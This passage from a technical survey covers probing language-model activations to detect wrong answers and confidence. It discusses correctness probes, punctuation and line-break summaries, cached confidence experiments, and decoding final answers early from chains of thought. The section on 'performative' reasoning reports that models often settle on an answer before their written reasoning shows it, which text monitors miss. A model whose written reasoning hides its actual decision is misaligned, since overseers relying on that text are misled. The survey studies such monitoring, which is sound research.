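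Transfer also depends on the model. Kazei trained correctness probes on one dataset and tested them on two others. In a Llama model, the probes kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, but in Gemma and Qwen models they lost all of it. Anyone who deploys a correctness probe should therefore train it on examples from the intended task, preferably in several varied sets, and repeat the transfer test for each new model.

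### The question route and the answer route

An activation at the answer tokens could reveal an error in two ways. Attention may have brought in information from the question, and the activation then reflects whether "Hartford" fits "capital" and "Connecticut". Or something about the answer itself may mark it as doubtful, regardless of the question. Luo and colleagues found evidence of both in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including two built for reasoning. They used PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects, along with TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions.

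They first calculated how strongly the probe's decision depended on attention to the key words of the question. The results clustered around two values, one close to zero and one much higher, which suggested that answers fall into two groups. They then carried out three interventions.

In the first test, for a probe that reads layer k, the researchers stopped every later token from attending to the key question words in layers 1 to k. They then recomputed the activations and gave them to the same probe. If the probe's prediction changed from right to wrong or the reverse, they called the answer question-anchored. Otherwise they called it answer-anchored. Blocking attention to randomly chosen question words changed the probe's estimates far less.

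This test alone cannot show that there are two mechanisms. The researchers sorted the answers by whether the prediction flipped, so the groups were bound to differ in how much their scores moved. Answers that the probe scores near its threshold also flip more easily. The other two interventions are more informative because they treat both groups the same way after the sorting.

For token patching, Luo and colleagues took questions the model had answered correctly and replaced their key words with those of another question. If "Ohio" replaces "Connecticut", for example, "Hartford" becomes a wrong answer, and a probe that relies on the question should now predict an error. Predictions flipped much more often for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones. In both groups, replacing key words had more effect than replacing random ones.

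For the third test, the researchers deleted the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The probe's estimates shifted substantially for question-anchored answers and hardly moved for answer-anchored ones. So for answer-anchored answers, the probe needs only the answer text, though it is unclear what it detects there. Some responses repeat key words from the question, as in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", so deleting the question doesn't remove those words. Such responses could be classed as answer-anchored even though the probe still compares the answer with the subject.

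Models also had better knowledge of the facts behind question-anchored answers. They answered these items correctly more often, and when asked beforehand whether they could answer with high confidence, they answered "no" less often. On PopQA, question-anchored answers tended to concern more popular subjects than answer-anchored ones did. A plausible explanation is that a model that has stored a fact can retrieve it through the words of the question, and the answer tokens then carry information about whether the answer agrees with that fact. If the model has no stored fact, there is nothing to compare the answer with, so the probe can use only the answer itself.

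A monitor's scores therefore depend least on the question when the subject is obscure, which is where models make more mistakes. Swapping the subject of the question makes a correct answer wrong but has little effect on an answer-anchored score. Good average accuracy on popular facts could hide this weakness.

A probe can distinguish the groups using the original activations, without any blocking, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93 in three models. To improve detection, Luo and colleagues trained one probe for each group and weighted the two scores by the estimated chance that the answer belonged to each. Averaged over the four datasets, this raised Llama 3 8B's AUROC from 0.797 to 0.833. Combining two ordinary probes gave only 0.809, so most of the gain came from the specialisation. A second method, which learns how much to strengthen or weaken the attention from answer to question, reached 0.860,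 but it requires running the model again with altered attention, which takes more compute than reading an existing activation.

### The first wrong token and the last answer token

*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) finds the strongest warning at the start of a wrong passage instead of the end. Snel and Oh used RAGTruth, a dataset in which annotators marked the exact words of a response that conflict with the supplied documents or lack support in them. They recomputed the output probabilities of Mistral-7B-Instruct and three Llama 2 models for these responses and calculated the entropy at each token. The formula is the same as for semantic entropy, but it is applied to the probabilities of all possible next tokens instead of the shares of the answer groups. It therefore measures uncertainty about a single word choice and requires only one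 response.

Each model had between 1,395 and 1,953 marked passages, with a median length of six to eight tokens. Snel and Oh grouped the tokens by their position in the passage and compared each group with unmarked tokens. Entropy gave an AUROC close to 0.8 for the first token in all four models, but barely above 0.5 for later tokens. Several related measures showed the same drop, and none worked at every position.

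Suppose that, after "The capital of Connecticut is", a model gives "Hartford" a probability of 40%, "New" 35% and "Bridgeport" 25%. The entropy is 1.56 bits. If the model samples "New", it may then give "Haven" a probability of 98%, which lowers the entropy to about 0.14 bits even though New Haven is the wrong answer.

The model picks each token from the activation one position earlier, so the high value for "New" is already available at "is". This value measures how evenly the model divides its probability among possible continuations just before it picks one.

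A correctness probe predicts whether the written answer is right. This requires the whole answer, because a first token such as "Adam" could begin either a right answer or a wrong one. By the last answer token, the model has processed the complete name and has been able to relate it to the question through attention. Entropy can therefore work best at the first wrong token even though a probe works best at the last answer token.

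Results from Orgad and colleagues support this account. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the lowest probability among the answer tokens gave an AUROC of 0.74, the mean 0.71 and the highest 0.51. Most of the evidence is in one low-probability token, and averaging it with the high-probability tokens that complete a name weakens the signal. The order reverses for probes, which perform better on the last answer token than on the first.

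*DRIFT* (2026) trained a detector on MMLU-Pro questions and Qwen2.5-7B's complete multi-step answers, then tested it on only the opening portion of each answer. AUROC rose steadily, by 0.049 overall, as that portion grew from 5% to 100% of the answer. The detector may have done worse on short portions partly because it was trained on complete answers.

The figure of 0.8 in the RAGTruth study may partly reflect the kind of word rather than whether the text was wrong. The comparison group contained all kinds of unmarked tokens, including many articles and word endings that a model can predict easily. Wrong passages often begin with a name or a number, where entropy tends to be higher even in correct text. Detectability also varied widely between responses. Snel and Oh expected activations to give a stronger signal than output probabilities, but did not test activations. A later detector, *Temporal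 Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), combines several signals and models how neighbouring tokens depend on each other, which suits monitors for long text.

### Finding the answer without labels

Using a second model to extract the answer requires an extra call for every response. Two approaches avoid this call, one by learning which tokens matter and the other by following a simple rule.

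*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) introduces HaMI, a method for training a hallucination detector using only one label per response. HaMI uses multiple-instance learning, in which labels apply to groups of items instead of single items. Here each response is a group and its tokens are the items. The method assumes that a correct response contains no hallucinated tokens and that a wrong one contains at least a few.

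A small neural network gives every token's activation a hallucination score. In a response of l tokens, HaMI keeps the k highest scores, where k is a tenth of l, rounded down, plus one. A 17-token answer therefore contributes two tokens. Training minimises

L = 1 − (mean of the top k scores in a wrong response) + (mean of the top k scores in a correct response)

together with a penalty for large jumps between neighbouring tokens. The first mean pushes up the most suspicious tokens in wrong responses. The second pushes down the tokens in correct responses that most resemble errors. As the scores change during training, so does the selection of tokens. No one tells the network where the answer is, but in examples that the researchers inspected, the selected tokens lay in or near it.

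To isolate the effect of token selection, Niu and colleagues replaced HaMI's learned selection with fixed positions. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on TriviaQA and SQuAD. Learned selection had a mean AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.848 for the last generated token, 0.828 for the token before it and 0.817 for the first token. The comparison did not include the exact answer tokens, so it doesn't show how much of their advantage HaMI recovers. The responses also averaged only 10 to 17.5 tokens, so there was little text after the answer that could make the last token less informative.

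Those scores come from the full version of HaMI, which also multiplies each activation by a factor that depends on how well several sampled answers agree. The basic version needs only one response. Its average gain over SAPLMA, an earlier probe that reads the last generated token, was 0.011 for the smaller Llama, 0.015 for Mistral and 0.044 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama across four datasets. The full version also transferred well, losing at most 4.5% of its AUROC on a new dataset. However, all four datasets ask for facts, and Orgad and colleagues also found transfer on factual tasks. A follow-up, *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), pools the activations before scoring them instead of scoring each token first.

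A detector that can choose among all tokens might also learn where errors usually occur. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied captions that models wrote for images. It found that an object's position in the caption predicted whether the model had invented the object about as well as established detectors that read internal signals. Those detectors' scores also correlated strongly with position. Comparing a text detector with a baseline that uses only token position would show whether the detector has the same problem.

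*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple rule for choosing which token to read. Models often answer a question in their first sentence, so a probe reads the activation at that sentence's last token. A short program finds the first full stop, skipping those in decimals, initials and common abbreviations. The rule needs no training, but the probe does.

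| Model, average over five question sets | AUROC at last generated token | AUROC at end of first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.725 | 0.875 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.853 | 0.869 |

The difference between the models comes largely from what they generate after answering. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, so the two positions were nearly the same. Llama often continued to the 30-token limit, repeating itself or drifting to other subjects, so its last token could fall in the middle of an irrelevant sentence. Cutting off this text also helped detectors that use no activations. For Llama, a measure of word overlap between answers rose from 0.620 to 0.819. Most of the large gain therefore comes from removing unwanted text, and the gain is smaller for a model that stops promptly.

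The rule works only when the answer comes first. When asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, Llama began with "No.", then noted that both were American and ended with "So the answer is yes". A monitor that reads only the first sentence would score an answer that the model later reversed. If a response reasons before it answers, the first sentence may contain no answer to score. Wang and colleagues mostly avoided such cases by asking for the briefest possible answers.

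When the first sentence does end with the answer, its final token is normally the full stop, so the rule selects the post-answer token instead of the answer itself.

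## The punctuation and line breaks after an answer

The activation at the full stop after an answer can indicate whether the answer is right, because attention lets it draw on the question and the finished answer. The token itself gives no clue, since it is the same after "Hartford" as after "New Haven". Several experiments suggest that language models use punctuation to store summaries, with the activation at the end of a clause collecting information about the clause, and that later tokens draw on this activation as well as on the words.

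### Summaries at commas and full stops

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) noticed this in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They gave Pythia-2.8B, an early open model, short stories such as one in which John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The story ended with "John feels very", and the researchers compared the logits of "nervous" and "excited". They then patched in values from a story with the preferences reversed. They also froze the attention weights, so that attention could not shift to other tokens and bypass the change.

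Patching each whole phrase about parties, including its comma, shrank the gap between the two logits by 75%. Patching only the comma shrank it by 37%, about as much as patching only the words before the comma, which shrank it by 38%. Full stops mattered more when irrelevant text separated the preference from the end of the story. Patching them had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them when there was no such text, and 1.15 times the effect when there were 22 irrelevant tokens.

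The pattern also appeared in real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Deleting the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, and deleting it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%. Deleting random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

Marks and Tegmark found something similar for truth in the patching experiment described earlier, which moved activations from a prompt about Toronto into one with the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada". In LLaMA-2-13B, three groups of activations pushed the output towards TRUE:

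- The first group was at the name of the city and probably represents which city it is.
- The second was at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it.
- The third was at the end of the prompt and already contained the verdict. When the researchers converted these activations directly into next-token predictions, words such as "true" and "TRUE" came out on top.

Marks and Tegmark proposed that the second group stores whether the statement is true. Patching alone cannot establish this, because it copies the whole activation, which may also contain the name of the city. The group's position does suggest that it summarises the full statement, and they used that position in their later work on truth directions. They also noted that summarisation at punctuation depends more on context in the largest LLaMA-2 model.

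### Differences between models

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested how much three small models depend on full stops and question marks. They first fine-tuned the models on logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Then, at each layer, they set the activations at these punctuation marks to zero to see whether the model needed them. They also set the activations at all other tokens to zero to see whether the punctuation alone was enough for a correct answer.

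| Model | Layers where punctuation was both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma 2B | None |

Much of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark, which by itself was necessary and sufficient in the last five layers. The question comes at the end of the puzzle, so the model may simply be preparing its answer at that token. The full stops were necessary in the first five layers but not sufficient there.

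A more direct test of summarisation replaced the activation at the first full stop with one from a different puzzle. If that full stop summarises its sentence, the model should answer as though the other puzzle's first sentence were in the prompt. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, this happened most often when the swap was at layer 4, in about 60% of cases for DeepSeek. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect. All three models are small and specially trained, but their differing results are a reason to test punctuation in each new model before relying on it.

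### Separating truth from the answer word

A probe at the answer token receives information about the answer word. If some words appear more often in true statements than in false ones, the probe can learn to recognize those words instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark saw a related problem when they plotted activations at the last word of each statement. Some of the main patterns grouped true and false statements ending in "China" together. For this reason, Marks and Tegmark used the activations at the full stop instead.

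In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured the effect of the full stop using pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." With the full stop, both sentences end in the same token. At layer 0, before the model has processed the text, a classifier at that token can only guess, so its AUROC is 0.5. Any difference at later layers must come from information that attention has moved to the full stop. Without the full stop, the last token is "star" or "planet", and the average AUROC at layer 0 across six models was 0.534.

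The choice also affected conclusions about how models represent truth. At the full stop, a probe using the whole activation beat one using a single direction by 0.094 AUROC on average. Without the full stop, the advantage shrank to 0.016. Vicidomini attributes the smaller advantage to the difference between the two words, which lies along a single direction and makes truth look simpler than it is.

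These experiments used small models reading prepared statements. The same risk applies to a probe that checks a model's own answers, because some names may be correct more often than others in the training data. Probing at the full stop reduces the risk but cannot remove it, because attention may copy the name there too. To show that a post-answer activation represents confidence, researchers need to change the activation and test whether the model's confidence changes as well.

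### Confidence on request or in advance

Kumaran and colleagues did this for stated confidence. Suppose a model has answered "Hartford" and someone then asks how sure it is. The model might work out its confidence only at that moment, by attending back to the question and the answer, which the researchers call the just-in-time hypothesis. Alternatively, it might evaluate the answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result, and retrieve it when asked, which they call cached retrieval.

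Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B and questions from TriviaQA. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break and a request to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and it ended with a colon. Each rating began with a different token, so the researchers could read the model's choice from a single prediction at that colon.

The request for a confidence rating comes after the line break, so it cannot affect the activation there. If the model computes confidence only on request, the line break may contain information about the answer but no confidence rating that a researcher could raise or lower. If the model stores confidence in advance, changing the activation at the line break should change the rating. This effect should also appear in earlier layers at the line break than at the final colon, because the model must store the information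 before retrieving it.

### Interventions at the line break

The researchers first steered the model with the confidence vector described earlier. They derived the vector only from trials with correct answers, so it could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Steering at the line break had the largest effect in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, it worked best in layers 30 to 35, as cached retrieval predicts.

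For patching, the researchers replaced the input vectors of the answer tokens with averages from other trials, which removed the information about what the answer had been. High ratings fell to the lowest class. The researchers then restored the original activation at one token and one layer. At layer 25, restoring the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the final colon recovered nearly all of it in late layers, which is unsurprising because the model produces the rating directly from that activation.

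Ablation tested whether the model's ratings depend on the stored information. Replacing the activation at the line break with an average over high- and low-confidence trials partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly at layer 25. The disruption may have been partial because other layers or tokens also carried the information.

| Position | Steering | Restoring after corruption | Replacing with an average |
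|---|---|---|---|
| Token just before the answer | No effect | No recovery | No effect |
| Last answer token | Effective | Not tested | Not tested |
| Line break after the answer | Effective, peak at layers 21–25 | Partial recovery, peak at layer 25 | Partial disruption, peak at layer 25 |
| Token after the line break | No effect | No recovery | No effect |
| Final colon | Effective, peak at layers 30–35 | Near-complete recovery, after layer 30 | Partial disruption, after layer 30 |

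Steering also failed at the first answer token and at an earlier colon in the instructions. It worked at the last answer token, but Kumaran and colleagues did not pursue that position because its activation represents both the answer and any judgement of it. Steering there could alter the rating by changing either one.

The line break might have the same problem if attention copies the answer there. To check, the researchers put the line break's activation from a trial with a low-confidence answer into a trial with a high-confidence answer, and the reverse. For comparison, they swapped activations between trials with similar confidence, which introduces a different question and answer but should not change the rating in a particular direction. They matched the trials by the length of the question and answer.

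The ratings fell when the activations swapped in at the line break came from low-confidence trials and rose when they came from high-confidence trials. These shifts were larger than the disruption from swaps between similar trials, and they peaked at layer 26. Swaps at the next token had no such effect. This is the best evidence that the line break holds confidence information not tied to a particular answer.

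Interventions can also produce odd results by pushing a model into a state it would never reach on its own. At the weaker steering strength, the altered activations stayed within the range the researchers saw between ordinary trials. At the stronger one, their direction fell slightly outside the middle 90% of that range. The changes were about as large at the next token, where they had no effect on confidence, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the effect.

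### From the answer to the rating

The researchers traced how the information travels by blocking attention between chosen positions over 12 consecutive layers and counting how often the rating changed. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, because the list of verbal ratings in the longer prompt put more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the final colon.

Stopping the line break from attending to the last answer token changed about 20% of the ratings, with the largest effect around layers 22 to 28. Stopping the final colon from attending to the line break changed about 21%, with the largest effect around layers 30 to 36. Stopping the colon from attending directly to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than stopping it from attending to the token after the line break. Information therefore moves from the answer to the line break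 and then to the colon.

With the long prompt, blocking the direct connection from the line break to the colon had no effect, but stopping all later tokens from attending to the line break changed about 20% of the ratings. The information therefore probably reached the colon through the tokens in between.

Another test with the long prompt measured how much of the flow passes through the line break. When no later token could attend to the last answer token, 50% of the ratings changed. When Kumaran and colleagues let only the line break attend to it, this fell to 20%, so the line break could make up for much, but not all, of the missing access. They conclude that their results rule out computation on request at the final colon. They regard cached retrieval as the main mechanism but accept that others may contribute.

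### What the signal adds to token probability

The stored signal could be a summary of how probable the model found the words of its answer. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues predicted stated confidence from six measures of the answer's token probabilities, and then from those measures together with the activation at the line break. They calculated the activation's own contribution as

R²(added) = R²(both) − R²(token probabilities)

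where R² is the share of the variation in stated confidence that a regression explains on held-out trials. As mentioned earlier, the six measures alone explained 10%. Adding the activation at layer 40 explained a further 38%, for a total of about 48%. The 38% is therefore what the activation adds to token probability, and not the full amount that a regression can predict from the line break.

The same paper also reports an R² of about 0.75 for the line break, from a separate regression that used only the activations. That regression compared the line break with the token just before the answer, which had an R² of about 0.2. Both analyses used ridge regression, which penalises large weights to prevent overfitting. The earlier one used a fixed penalty, and this one used the penalty that worked best for the token before the answer. Kumaran and colleagues do not explain the gap between 0.48 and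 0.75, but the penalty is a likely cause. Each Gemma activation contains 5,376 numbers and there were only about 3,000 trials, so a regression with too weak a penalty would overfit badly. The 38% figure is suitable for comparing the activation with token probability and the 0.75 figure for comparing positions, but subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the additional information as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The regressions show that the six probability measures cannot account for this information, but they do not identify what it is. Even with this information, stated confidence distinguished right from wrong answers less accurately than the average log probability of the answer tokens did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

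### Positions that do not affect the rating

Steering, patching and ablating the activation at the token just before the answer did not change the model's confidence rating. The model uses this activation to choose the first word of the answer, so changing it should have changed the rating if the rating simply reflected how strongly the model favoured that word. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model mainly bases its rating on a later evaluation of the complete answer.

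The experiment shows only that the position before the answer has no detectable direct effect on the rating once the answer is fixed. The answer was already in the prompt, so changing the activation at that position could not change the answer. During ordinary generation, the same change might produce a different answer and therefore a different rating.

Probes could also decode correctness and stated confidence from tokens after the line break, including the next token and the colon within the instructions, but changing the activations at these tokens did not affect the rating. Both results are possible because attention lets every later token collect information from the answer and the line break. A probe will find that information wherever it is present, but changing the copy at one token affects the rating only if the model uses that copy to compute the rating.

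### Other models and tasks

The main results also held when Gemma gave a rating from 0 to 100, and on mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, interventions again worked at the line break and failed at the next token, and the effects at the final colon came in later layers. Steering had a weaker effect than in Gemma.

Magistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, reasons at length before it gives an answer. Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the question, the reasoning and the answer, then restored only the line break that followed, which recovered a substantial part of the stated confidence. Swapping activations at the line break also changed the stated confidence, mainly by raising low ratings. The model called about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left few low-confidence trials.

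Replacing Magistral's activation at the line break with an average had no more effect than doing so at the next token. Probes suggest that, at the final colon, the model could still get information about its stated confidence from the reasoning. This information increased over the course of the reasoning and was about as strong at the last reasoning token as at the line break. In such a model, the line break is one of several useful places to read confidence.

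### Detecting and correcting errors

If a model evaluates its answer at the line break, it might use the result to notice mistakes. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 7,227 trivia questions. Gemma 3 27B answered each question, then saw its answer again and judged whether it was correct. Finally, the researchers asked what it now believed the right answer was.

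Gemma approved 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. The second attempt raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. The researchers trained probes on the activation at the line break, which came before the request to check the answer. They compared these probes with the best prediction they could make from stated confidence, token probabilities and, where relevant, the strength of the model's yes/no verdict.

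| What the researchers predicted | AUROC without activations | AUROC of line-break probe |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on all answers | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Verdict on wrong answers | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether the model changed a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer became right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

In the first row, the probe did better than the prediction without activations, even though that prediction also used the actual correctness of the answer. The activations therefore largely contain Gemma's judgment of its answer before anyone asks for it. But the first two rows measure only how well the probe predicts that judgment. A monitor for errors needs labels of actual correctness, because Gemma judged most of its wrong answers to be correct, and a monitor trained to predict those judgments would miss many of the same mistakes.

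The last row covers 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed. About a third of the changes produced a correct answer. The model's outputs were not useful for predicting which changes would do so, and the probe predicted this only weakly. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the corresponding AUROCs were 0.575 without activations and 0.679 with the probe. A system could in principle use this signal to request a second attempt only when it is likely to help, but at this accuracy it would often choose wrongly.

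The probe did better, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86, when the researchers replaced Gemma's answers with wrong ones written by GPT-4o. This was a different and possibly easier task, because Gemma had originally answered most of these questions correctly. Probes for successful correction also failed to transfer between tasks. A probe trained on trivia scored 0.547 on changed wrong answers about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and one trained on that sentence task scored 0.477 on trivia.

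The researchers then tested whether Gemma uses the line break when it checks an answer. They measured error detection with d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(share of right answers approved) − z(share of wrong answers approved)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means the model approves right and wrong answers equally often. Corrupting the answer tokens lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the last answer token at layer 15 reversed about 100% of that drop, and restoring the line break at layer 30 reversed about 74%. Restoring the token after the line break had no effect, although probes could predict the verdict from it.

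Replacing only the line break with an average did not impair error detection, but replacing the last answer token lowered d′ to 0.82 at layer 27. Replacing both at that layer lowered it further, to 0.31. The two tokens therefore seem to hold overlapping information, and the last answer token can compensate for the loss of the line break. In the experiments on stated confidence, by contrast, replacing the line break alone had some effect.

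### Deciding whether to answer

Models may also use confidence to decide whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They first measured the models' confidence in their choices, then repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer.

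Confidence in the first round predicted which questions a model would decline in the second. For GPT-4o, the effect of confidence was about ten times that of question difficulty or of features of the question's wording. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence, estimated from calibrated token probabilities, was about 77%. Adding stated confidence improved the predictions in all four models, even though it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Declining therefore seems to depend on more than the probability of the chosen option.

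The researchers also steered Gemma 3 27B at the last prompt token, just before it chose an option. Without steering, it declined to answer 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% under the strongest low-confidence steering and 53.7% under the strongest high-confidence steering.

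The steering vector came from trials that differed in the gap between Gemma's confidence in its best option and its confidence in declining. It may therefore represent a preference for answering as well as confidence in the answer. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability between declining and the other options. This result fits either interpretation, because a preference for answering would shift the same probabilities.

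Steering before the answer failed in the experiments on stated confidence, but those experiments concern a different decision. When Gemma chooses between four options and declining, it makes the choice at the last prompt token, so changing that activation can affect the choice directly. When it rates an answer already in the text, it can use the evaluation stored after the answer.

The last prompt token also contained more information about stated confidence in the multiple-choice task, where a probe explained 39% of the variation after Gemma had read all four options. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, a probe explained almost none. Even at the last prompt token, a probe for correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.59. Reading this position would therefore do little to identify wrong answers in this task, although changing it strongly affects whether Gemma answers.

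## Confidence along a chain of thought

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Thousands of tokens may separate the last prompt token from the answer tokens. In between, the model can propose and drop an answer, or make and correct a mistake, so its confidence can change many times. In the reasoning model Magistral, information about stated confidence increased as the reasoning went on.

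A probe applied partway through the reasoning might predict which final answer the model will give, whether that answer will be right, or whether the latest step contains an error. When a model settles early on a wrong answer, a probe for the final answer should show high confidence, while a good correctness probe should not.

### Decoding the final answer early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested how early one can predict a model's final choice. They used two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and two sets of questions with four options each. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 harder, graduate-level science questions. They cut each chain of thought at many points and predicted the eventual answer in three ways:

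- An attention probe took a learned weighted average of the activations so far and gave a probability for each option. The researchers trained it on MMLU responses cut at random points.
- Forced answering ended the reasoning early and made the model choose an option at once.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial reasoning and named the answer the model seemed to have settled on, or replied that it could not tell.

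On new MMLU questions, the attention probe for DeepSeek-R1 was right 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the reasoning. A linear probe on a single token was right 32% of the time, close to the 28% for an attention probe trained on random labels. The model's current answer is evidently not available in the same form at every token, so a probe that reads one arbitrary token will usually miss it.

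On MMLU, the attention probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the text monitor could identify the answer. For example, when asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe assigned the final answer a probability above 90% throughout. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On GPQA, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually, which suggests that the models needed the written steps to reach an answer.

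To measure the difference, the researchers compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and of the text monitor rose over the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the two slopes was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so its reasoning on hard questions still looked partly performative. These gaps depend on how the researchers instructed the monitor, which was not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. A monitor with more freedom to guess would probably have named many MMLU answers sooner.

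Larger models settled on an answer earlier. The probe's average accuracy on MMLU was 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and 73% for a 32-billion-parameter one. A larger model can probably recall more of the answers without working them out.

The probe's probabilities for DeepSeek-R1 were well calibrated on MMLU and, without retraining, on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, they were well calibrated on MMLU but too high on GPQA. Good calibration makes it possible to stop the reasoning once the probe's probability for an answer is high enough, and use that answer. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA at similar accuracy, presumably for other thresholds.

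Early stopping loses the corrections a model would have made later. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence in one option had risen to 90% by step 38, when DeepSeek-R1 corrected its reading of the question from Python 2 to Python 3 and changed its answer. A system that stopped at 90% would have returned the rejected option. The method also needs a fixed set of options, because a probe with four outputs cannot produce an open-ended answer.

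### Information peaks at "So", "Hmm" and "Wait"

A monitor could focus on certain reasoning tokens if the answer is easier to read at those tokens than at others. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, reported that information about the correct answer peaks at a few tokens, many of them words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait".

The mutual information of two quantities is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is hard to calculate for vectors of thousands of numbers, so Qian and colleagues used a substitute, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion:

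HSIC = tr(K_X H K_Y H) / (n − 1)²

K_X is a table of similarities between every pair of n activations, and K_Y is the same for the n answers paired with them. Similarity is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones. H subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting table. The result is high when items with similar activations also have similar answers. It measures dependence but does not give information in bits. The paper plots a separate curve for each problem without defining which n items enter the calculation, so the height of a peak is hard to interpret.

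The researchers ran six reasoning models on 100 competition mathematics problems. At each generated token, they compared the model's last-layer activation with its activation when it read the reference solution. A token counted as a peak if the value from this comparison exceeded the third quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range, a common rule for outliers. Between 0.5% and 5% of tokens were peaks. The models that the reasoning models were trained from showed weaker peaks. The analysed reasoning averaged about 510 tokens and never exceeded 512, so it probably covered only the opening of longer solutions.

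Qian and colleagues labelled the peaks by converting their activations into next-token predictions, so an activation labelled "Wait" comes one position before the word itself. The frequent predictions included "So", "Hmm" and "Wait", but also "Let" and "The", and in one model "the" and "we". Many peaks may therefore mark the start of a new sentence or step, whether or not the model is reconsidering anything.

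Qian and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the probability of a wrong answer:

p(error) ≤ ½ [H(y) − Σ I(y; h_j | h_1, …, h_j₋₁)]

H(y) is the initial uncertainty about the correct answer y. Each term in the sum is the information about y that activation h_j adds beyond what the earlier activations contain. To find the peaks, however, the researchers compared each activation with the answer without subtracting what earlier activations already contained. A peak could therefore reflect only information from earlier activations, which would leave the limit unchanged.

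A suppression experiment gives more direct evidence that the words matter. When the researchers set the probability of the peak words to zero, accuracy on three mathematics tests fell considerably. Suppressing the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, had little effect. However, "So" and "Let" are common words, and suppressing a common word disturbs more of the text than suppressing a rare one. Accuracy also did not fall steadily as more words were suppressed. Models that could not write "Wait" sometimes wrote "But wait" instead.

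### "Wait" before and after the answer

Hwang, Heo and colleagues found in *Oops, Wait* (2026) that "wait" has different roles at different stages of reasoning. They cut the reasoning at successive points, prompted the model to answer, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. This probability often rose suddenly, and they called the point of the largest rise the "probability jump". They then sorted every "wait" by whether it came before or after the jump.

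Before the jump, "wait" typically introduced a new idea or an objection to the current approach. After it, the model usually had the solution and was checking it, as in "Wait, but let me double-check". Hwang and colleagues located the jump using the correct answer and the complete reasoning. A live monitor has neither, so it would need another signal, such as a probe for the final answer, to distinguish real uncertainty from a routine check of a settled answer.

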